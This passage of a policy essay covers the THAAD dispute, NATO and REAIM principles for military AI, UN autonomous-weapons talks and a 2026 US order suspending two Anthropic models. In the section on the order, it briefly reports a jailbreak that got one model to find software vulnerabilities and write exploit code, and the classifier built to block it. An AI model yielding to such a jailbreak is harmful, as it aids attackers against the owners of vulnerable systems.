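The two governments have disagreed ever since about whether Seoul made a promise. Kang told parliament in November that Seoul had only reaffirmed its existing stance and was not considering any limits on how the alliance used the battery (The Korea Post). Yet The Diplomat (2017) noted that when China described South Korea's "commitments" after a ministers' meeting, Seoul did not deny it. Chung reports that South Korean officials used the word "position" with the Chinese and "intention" with the Americans.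 When Nam Gwan-pyo, who had negotiated the text, denied in 2020 that there had been a promise, a Chinese spokesman replied that the two countries had agreed to handle THAAD "step by step" (The Asia Business Daily's *China Responds to THAAD 'Three No's Agreement' Denial*).

In August 2022, after the conservative Yoon Suk-yeol had become president, Beijing expanded its earlier claim, saying that Seoul had officially announced a policy of "three nos and one restriction". The restriction was on the use of the existing battery (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*). Seoul replied that the three nos were "not a promise or an agreement", and Yoon's government treated them as a previous government's position that it could change, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Beijing wags finger at Seoul on Thaad, Three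 Nos*.

Seoul has the better case on the wording. The published text contains no promise on any of the three points, and Kang rejected the "one restriction" within a month of it. But Beijing eased its pressure right after hearing the three statements, and Moon's government must have known why. The statements worked as a bargain even if nobody had written one down. Chung also reports that the president's office deleted a phrase from a draft that limited the South Korean position to "the current situation". The deletion is hard to explain if Seoul only meant to describe its policy at the time.

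China did not get the battery removed, but the South Korean government would now have to break with its own public statements, and risk another boycott, to accept a second one. The Asan Forum considers it possible that China aimed to affect later decisions. If so, the retaliation partly worked. Moon gained less than he had hoped. Group tours and some other business gradually recovered, but Xi and his prime minister both raised THAAD again within weeks.

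### Whether secrecy helped

Park had better reasons for moving fast and telling few people than her critics allow. North Korea was testing weapons every few months. A long public debate would have given China more time to threaten South Korean companies before anything was in place, much as Moscow used the four years after 1979 to encourage the protests. A vote in parliament might have failed, as one did in Turkey in 2003. Installing two launchers before the election also narrowed Moon's choices, which was presumably one of the aims.

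The access road to the Seongju base is so narrow that a small crowd could block it, prosecutors said in February 2026 at the first hearing in a case against Moon's former national security adviser and two other officials. The three are on trial, accused of arranging for plans to move equipment to the base to be leaked to protesters in 2018 and 2020. They deny the charges. Their lawyers said that parliament and the press had received some of the information at the same time, and that the 2020 operation succeeded anyway (The Financial News' *'THAAD Secrets Leak' Moon Jae-in Security Officials Deny Charges at First Trial* (2026)).

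This justifies hiding the date of a convoy, but not excluding the foreign ministry from the decision or denying for nearly two years that there was a decision to make. The process was also slow during that time.

Despite the narrow consultation, the battery stayed in place through Park's removal and the presidency of her successor, Moon, whose envoys had criticised it in Beijing. But the lack of wider consultation left the base unfinished. *South Korea's China policy* reported in 2020 that the golf course had yet to become a proper military site, and in August 2022 the government still had not given the base full approval, officially for environmental reasons. Moon's party had little reason to hurry because it had no part in the original decision. Wider consultation might have given it a reason, though Moon would still have been inclined to delay because he hoped for talks with China and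 North Korea.

### The battery in 2026

During the war with Iran in March 2026, American forces moved the launchers from Seongju to Osan Air Base and removed interceptors. President Lee Jae-myung said his government had objected to the removal of air defence weapons but could not fully enforce its position. An official quoted by the Washington Post said the allies had consulted fully. Both statements can be true, because the United States owns the weapons and consultation gives South Korea no veto over where they go.

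General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in Korea, told senators in April that the THAAD system was still in the country and that he expected it to stay, but that munitions were "sitting right now waiting to move" (Military Times' *US did not move defense system from Korea, general says* (2026)). Reports differ on when the launchers returned to Seongju. Military sources told The Korea Times (2026) in March that the launchers had already gone back after unloading, while The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026) reported their return on 21 June. The American command declined to comment. All six launchers were at Seongju by then, but that does not show how many of the 48 interceptors they can carry had returned with them.

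## Principles for military AI: NATO and the REAIM summits

A government can refuse to host an ally's missile battery, but it has less control over how an ally uses artificial intelligence (AI). Armies use AI to sort intelligence, pick out possible targets and steer drones, and each country can run the software in its own forces without asking anyone. Allied governments that worried about how others would use AI usually had no deployment to approve or block, so they negotiated principles for its use.

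NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. Wider groups of states endorsed similar lists at three international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the latest in February 2026. None of these texts is legally binding. Governments at the United Nations have been arguing about rules for autonomous weapons since 2014.

### NATO's six principles

NATO defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021. It commits the allies and NATO bodies to six principles for any AI system they develop or consider deploying. The table follows NATO's published summary. VentureBeat's *NATO launches AI strategy and 1B fund as defense race heats up* also quotes the passage on bias.

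| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Respect for national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law | How each state reads the law |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Whether a person has to approve each attack |
| Explainability and traceability | Systems that people can understand and review | Whether NATO or the member state checks them |
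| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with tests of safety, security and robustness | How much testing is enough |
| Governability | The ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off | How closely someone has to watch it |
| Bias mitigation | Steps to minimise bias, for example by gender or ethnicity | How much bias is acceptable |

The word "appropriate" helped governments agree, as "rotational" did in 2016. The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is acceptable both to a government that wants a person to approve every strike and to one that would let an officer switch on a system and take responsibility for whatever it does.

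The lawfulness principle adds little, because the allies already had to obey the laws it refers to. The reliability principle is more demanding, and a state that fielded an untested targeting system would plainly breach it.

Five of the six principles, all except lawfulness, closely follow those the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020. The United States, the dominant ally, therefore had almost nothing to concede. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), a research institute in Tallinn, notes that allied cohesion on AI depended on American leadership, as it does in many other areas.

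Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, describe how the alliance prepared for such decisions, drawing on interviews with senior NATO officials in Brussels in March 2023. An early road map from 2019, drafted without NATO's own science organisation, listed "data" and "space" among its seven technologies. A fuller technology strategy followed in February 2021. About a quarter of NATO's personnel helped establish it and put it into practice, which Herzog and Kunertova call a collective learning exercise. Delegations from small countries without their own experts learned on the job. Their inexperience may have made agreement easier, since a delegation that is still learning what a technology does is unlikely to fight hard over the rules for it.

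The members differed more over spending and China than over ethics. The United States spent several times as much each year on emerging technology as all of Europe. It aimed much of its military AI effort at China, which Britain and most eastern members also regarded as a rival. France and Germany had close economic ties with China, and President Emmanuel Macron said in 2023 that Europe should avoid "crises that are not ours". The six principles name no adversary, so the allies could adopt them without settling these differences.

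NATO also wanted to impress people outside government. Many of the programmers it needed did not want to work on weapons, and in October 2022 a group of robot makers led by Boston Dynamics pledged not to arm their products. According to Herzog and Kunertova, NATO hoped that published principles would show such companies that it was an ethical partner.

### Who checks

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who can come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO says the board's main product will be a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO's own bodies will have to meet once the board issues it. Until then, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own work against the principles.

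Allies can choose whether to use the board's tools, and the board has instructions not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". Herzog and Kunertova conclude that NATO has neither the capacity nor the mandate to monitor its members, and that the strategy's success depends entirely on national authorities. Anyone could see whether the cruise missiles had arrived in 1983, but an ally today has no comparable way to find out whether another ally tested a targeting program properly.

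NATO released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, during its Washington summit. At first it published only a summary with few details, as Breaking Defense reported in *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The revised strategy kept the six principles and added material on generative AI, which produces text, code and images. NATO wrote in the summary that it was vital to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

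The revision set out a stronger procedure for adopting AI than for restraining its use. Allies are to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI through NATO's defence planning process, in which they agree on the forces each member should provide and review one another's progress. For responsible use, the revision promised more standards, assessment templates and test facilities. These may help, but a government that neglects them will not have to explain itself to its allies as it would in defence planning.

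### The American declaration and the three summits

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there, and revised it that November. The declaration asks states to review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, test systems, and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. Much of this would have been familiar to NATO members from their own strategy, but the declaration was open to any government.

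The summits produced texts of their own. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, compares their endorsements. The last row also uses the endorsement list that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs keeps in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Text | Year | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
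| Political Declaration | 2023 | Almost 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

At the A Coruña summit on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed 20 principles for military AI (Waldersee, 2026). The principles were more concrete than the earlier texts. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to set clear chains of command and share information about how they oversee military AI. Most newspapers covered the summit through Waldersee's Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

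### Why fewer governments signed in 2026

Somewhat fewer states refused to endorse the text than the initial figure of 35 endorsements suggests. Five more had endorsed it by 26 February, according to RSIS, and the Spanish list later reached 45, so some of the states missing on the day had probably just been waiting for instructions. The later total is still well below the number of endorsements at Seoul.

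Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Spanish list, which offers a rough test of this explanation, includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. It omits the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

Poland and the Baltic states rely heavily on American protection against Russia, and may not have wanted to sign a text that Washington had just declined. The penalty for breaking ranks, R in the first section's inequality, could in this case have counted against signing, because their most important ally had not signed. But Finland, Norway and Romania are also close to Russia or its war in Ukraine, and all three endorsed the text, as did Ukraine itself. A country may also be missing only because its ministry never got around to signing.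 Montenegro may be one such case, though this is only a guess.

Another explanation is that some governments were uneasy about endorsing specific policies, even in a text without legal force. Poland and the Baltic states had already decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, so they were presumably wary of new limits on weapons. Finland complicates this explanation too, because it left the mine treaty but still signed in A Coruña.

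The text became more concrete and the United States changed its position between the same two summits, so the totals cannot show which mattered more. Domestic policy is enough to explain the US change. The International Centre for Defence and Security cites a presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of the most capable AI and a Pentagon strategy with similar aims, and argues that Washington increasingly prioritizes speed and rejects regulatory constraints. The United States might well have declined a vaguer text too, as China had already done in Seoul.

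### The prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead, according to a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

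In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which two players would both be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. These invented scores show the outcome for one state, with higher numbers better:

| | Adversary holds back | Adversary goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State goes ahead | 4 | 1 |

Going ahead scores one point more than holding back, whatever the adversary does. If the adversary has the same scores, both sides go ahead and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

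Suppose the state signs a text promising to hold back, and would lose d in reputation and trust by breaking it. If d is less than 1, the state still does better by going ahead, so signing doesn't change its choice. If d is more than 1, the state keeps its promise. If the adversary has made the same promise and would lose as much by breaking it, both hold back and get 3. But if the adversary has promised nothing and goes ahead, the state gets 0, when it could have had 1 by refusing to sign. A text without Russia or China is therefore most attractive to such a state when the state would lose little by breaking it. This would help explain why support fell as the REAIM texts became more concrete.

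The Netherlands still signed, and many of the 20 principles are not restraints of this kind. An army that tests its drones before using them loses some time, but it is also less likely to hit its own soldiers, so it has a reason to test them regardless of what Russia does. The dilemma is more serious for a rule that a person must approve every attack, because it could slow an army by seconds in a fight against machines that attack without approval.

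Brekelmans also assumes that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race. An American administration that expects to beat China may prefer the race, and it would then refuse to hold back even if inspectors could guarantee that China would. Inspections can help governments that distrust each other only if both want to stop.

### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets by processing sensor readings rather than through human input. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states, like NATO's, decide by consensus.

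In March 2026 the chair of an expert group said progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons was urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The group had until September to agree on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations. On its last day, 4 September, American and Russian opposition left the result in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*), but the group adopted its final report by consensus that day, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to turn them into a binding protocol within a year.

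Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Two NATO members, Belgium and the United States, were thus on opposite sides. Ukraine, which uses AI-equipped drones against Russia, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported.

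Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Delegates then argued through the night over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported, but did not commit to making it binding. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

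The word "elaborate", like NATO's own drafting, lets allies read the same text differently. Belgium can tell its parliament that states have begun to write rules, and the United States can say that it has promised nothing. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the stronger case for the next two years, because nothing in the decision restricts any weapon before 2028. Whether the outcome proves significant depends on what the experts recommend, and Russia or the United States can block those recommendations too.

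Consensus also works differently in Geneva. Greece kept quiet over Kosovo partly to keep its allies' goodwill, but Russia has no goodwill to lose among the treaty's supporters. Russia's obstruction may also have spared the United States some embarrassment, since activists directed most of their complaints about delay at Russia.

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider moving to another forum, as the allies did over Turkey's defence in 2003. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a vote in a UN General Assembly committee, according to the Red Cross. A vote there commits a government to very little, so fewer would probably accept a treaty. Governments banned anti-personnel mines outside the Geneva process in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would bind only the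 states that joined it, and frontline allies could later leave it, as several have left the mine ban.

### What the principles change in practice

The six principles most clearly affect NATO's own bodies, where project leaders must complete assessments and will eventually need certification. These bodies account for a small part of allied military AI, because member states own nearly all the weapons. A small country without an AI policy can also adopt the board's tools instead of writing its own, which takes few resources and helps its systems work with those of its neighbours.

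The principles also mattered to Europeans because they buy many of their weapons from the United States. The International Centre for Defence and Security explains that they assumed American weapons using AI would continue to comply with the principles both sides had accepted. This was reasonable in 2021, when Washington had written most of the same rules for itself. The centre argues that in President Trump's second term, the United States cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. It did not have to reopen the strategy to do so. The principles had recorded what the dominant ally already believed, and they gave the other allies no way to hold it to them when its views changed.

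A European defence ministry can still write the principles into a purchase contract, for example by demanding test records and a way to switch the system off. "Reliability" would then be a contractual obligation for the supplier. Whether an American company would agree depends on how much it needs the sale.

NATO's plan for AI-assisted drones along its eastern flank requires humans to choose the targets, which the six principles do not. Under "clear human responsibility", a commander could let drones choose their own targets as long as the commander took the blame for mistakes. The drone rule is also easier to check, because inspectors can examine the controls to see whether a drone can attack a target nobody has selected.

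Even so, how much control the rule gives a human depends on how crews work. If an operator watches a video feed and picks out a vehicle, a human has clearly chosen the target. If software marks 40 vehicles and the operator has two minutes to approve them, that leaves three seconds for each, and the software has mostly made the choice. If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator after the choice, its software may have to determine whether the vehicle below is still the one the operator picked.

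Russia is unlikely to accept the same limit. Herzog and Kunertova mention a Russian attack drone, the KUB-BLA, that uses AI to identify targets by itself. If such drones perform much better in a war than drones that follow the limit, NATO commanders will press for a looser rule, and the allies' general principles would allow one. The rule will probably last as long as commanders can follow it without losing too many battles, or as long as voters in enough member states insist on it.

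The alliance's other plans favour faster adoption. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* presents innovation as an important part of the allies' 5 percent spending pledge. European members have adopted military AI unevenly, and the Tallinn institute wants them to be able to use it without the United States. They would then be freer to apply their own standards, but they would need their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The leading ones are American, and Washington restricted two of them in June 2026.

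## The United States restricts two frontier AI models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop giving foreigners access to two of its frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

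A deployment limit is a commitment to release or use an AI system only under stated conditions, or not at all. The United States, the dominant ally, imposed this one alone, on an American company. It had declined to endorse the REAIM principles in February, but it was willing to restrict AI when it could set the terms itself.

### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws. In June the programme grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Next Web's *US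 control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The company asked what the problem was, since the Commerce Department had tested Fable without finding significant concerns. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

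The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

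Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, sets out the two legal grounds for the order. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against diversion, which covers items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

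The restrictions eased in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for listed American organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to those American organisations, with other partners still waiting |

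On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees could also use the model. Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

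Allies had much less leverage over these controls than they would have had over a missile deployment. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that such models stay on American servers and only access to them crosses borders. Germany and Italy could set conditions in 1979 because the missiles had to be based in Europe, whereas Anthropic needed Europe only for customers.

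### What each side thought the danger was

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

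Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that OpenAI's best model at the time had the capabilities in question.

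Officials may have had another reason for the order. They suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Anthropic's two statements don't mention this. If true, it would explain the order better than the jailbreak does. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so a ban on foreigners alone would be an odd remedy for it.

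Even so, a fear of Chinese intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off Canadians and Germans. The best defence of such a broad ban is that officials would have needed time to draw up a list of safe countries, and a Chinese agency could have used a front company in one of them.

*Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that allies also thought the models were dangerous, especially to banks, but many were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. For them the shutdown was itself a security risk. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives made a similar point in a letter asking Lutnick to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a former White House cyber official who warned of a "closing window" to strengthen defences before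 attackers made full use of such models.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon adversaries would have something comparable. Keeping Mythos from them would be worth some inconvenience to allies if they were years behind, but a pause would mostly delay defenders if they were only months behind. Some evidence that the gap was short came later, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. However, one benchmark is weak evidence of skill in cyberattacks.

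### The talks at Evian and the silence at Ankara

There is no sign that Washington consulted any ally before issuing the order. Britain, at least, could have given an informed opinion, because its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. On 14 June the European Commission was still working out how the order affected European users and warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the next day that Europe was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)).

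The Group of Seven (G7), an annual forum of large democracies, happened to begin its summit at Evian in France that day. Representatives of several countries discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies. Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* that the discussions were mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. A White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies".

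French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might shut off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also appealed to common interests, but praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI affects financial stability, productivity and jobs.

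Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the "trusted partners" idea as an emerging compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The phrase was vague enough for everyone to use, and Lutnick used it to mean American organisations in his letter nine days after the summit.

The Evian talks probably did not end the controls. Anthropic met American officials every day, and its co-founder Tom Brown could go through the models' behaviour "line‑by‑line" with government specialists, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The company and the government trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and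 computing power for joint research. The allies may have added to the pressure for a settlement, but Washington and the company agreed the terms between themselves. On 3 July it was still unclear when allied countries would get Anthropic's models back, Axios reported. Fable 5 had returned worldwide two days earlier, so the uncertainty mainly concerned Mythos.

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Before the summit, The Next Web, relaying Politico, reported that the closing statement would mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, and that she expected them to talk on the sidelines instead. The US State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone because it was being reorganised. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies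 that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

The United States lost little by avoiding a formal debate because, unlike in 1979, it could act regardless of NATO's position. A debate in the North Atlantic Council could at most have produced a statement, which the United States could also have blocked.

### Whether speed justified acting alone

In June 2026, officials could use Dulles's argument that action should come before discussion in an emergency. If attackers could already use a jailbreak, each day of talks would have given them another day to exploit it, and telling dozens of governments how it worked might have helped it spread. In a government test, Mythos had also found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, which made the worst case easier to imagine.

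A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose consultation would take *t* days and lead to the right decision. Let *q* be the probability that the jailbreak is serious, and H the extra harm that attackers would then do each day. D is what defenders lose each day the models are off, and T is the loss of trust from surprising the allies. Switching the models off first is better if

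q·H·t > D·t + T, or q > (D + T/t) / H

Take H as 10, D as 2 and T as 6.

| Time needed to consult | Probability above which acting first is better |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.80 |
| 3 days | 0.40 |
| 12 days | 0.25 |

Officials can act first on fairly weak evidence if they expect allies to argue for two weeks, but they need to be almost certain if the allies could answer within a day. H should count only the harm that attackers could not do with other models. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same harm, H was close to zero and no value of *q* would justify the order. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos 5 might have justified the order if officials had good evidence of it.

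The argument that the government had to act quickly applies mainly to the first few days. Once the models were off, it could have consulted its allies without giving attackers any more time. Lutnick had dinner with their leaders three days after signing the order, yet the first exemption, on 26 June, covered only American organisations. The Three Wise Men of 1956 would have expected Washington to explain its decision to its allies, but Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, even to the company that had to obey it.

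Hendrix reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same government had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. Hendrix also finds it inconsistent with a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order, which said that no company should be able to disable an AI system the American military depends on. The government then made Anthropic cut allies off from a model that mattered to their security.

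European critics worried more about dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation that relies on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". This is a new form of the fear of abandonment, since an ally could lose a means of defence even if its defence treaty stayed the same. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the reversals did not help security and were bad for investors.

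Officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause, but within 18 days the order got them a stronger safeguard and a promise of early access to future models. A more cooperative company might have offered both without a shutdown, but the two sides disagree about how cooperative Anthropic was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less than cooperative over the jailbreak, while a source close to the company said it had met officials daily since they first contacted it.

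Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic were arguing over whether one borderline case was an emergency. But the companies drafting it lose money when a government restricts their models, so allied governments would probably want their own experts to check the scores.

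### Access to American models after July

The US government continued to control releases after lifting the order. At the end of June it asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. The White House made this request, whereas the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic, and companies were unsure who was in charge, according to KEYT. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release, but the government had not yet set up the procedure. The Next Web later reported that a government scheme called Gold Eagle brought this voluntary review closer to being a condition of release. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, objected that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules".

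Britain had been among the few countries allowed to evaluate Mythos early, but its access then came into doubt. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in early September. Later that month, a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the justification as "Because they're American companies". The request may explain Anthropic's refusal, though the company gave no public reason.

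The British lobbied against the request, and on 12 October their AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test models before release. Britain may have succeeded partly because AISI, the best-funded government body of its kind, can find weaknesses in American models before attackers do. Most allies cannot offer a comparable service. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

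Narayan had reason to be careful, since no published arrangement guarantees allies notice of the next restriction or a chance to comment on it. The Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework, so allied governments can't tell what would lead to another order. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), the administration's new AI task force told developers in October to report security incidents involving their models. If those reports go only to the US government, allies will still depend on it to share them.

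The United States and nine partners signed a wider agreement on 15 November, the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind AI. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists Britain as the only other NATO member. The signatories will set up working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and security, and these groups could eventually discuss access to models. But the declaration is mainly about keeping sensitive technology from hostile actors, and the text quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) does not limit what the United States may withhold from a partner.

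EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were still expected to sign the following week. A government can dislike the terms but fear exclusion more, much as the Dutch cabinet did when it slowly moved towards the shared nuclear fleet in 1963. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, had said in September that he wanted the EU to work with the United States on AI, but that Washington would not let Europeans regulate American companies so heavily that the United States could not beat China (Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*).

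The June shutdown also strengthened the case for European alternatives. Virkkunen had immediately cited it as a reason to depend less on foreign technology, and two European companies, Helsing and Mistral, had already formed an alliance to build AI for defence. At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen told EU leaders that technological sovereignty would require investment of at least €500 billion. Report.az's *Costa* (2026) says this would cover chips, computing capacity and advanced models. The EU expects to raise about €30 billion, 6 percent of that sum, for seven large computing centres.

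Spending on this scale would take years to produce a substitute for Mythos, if it ever did, and European defenders will want the American models in the meantime. The Commission has promised to propose how to pay for the rest, and the leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

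## How allies could agree on a shared limit on AI deployment

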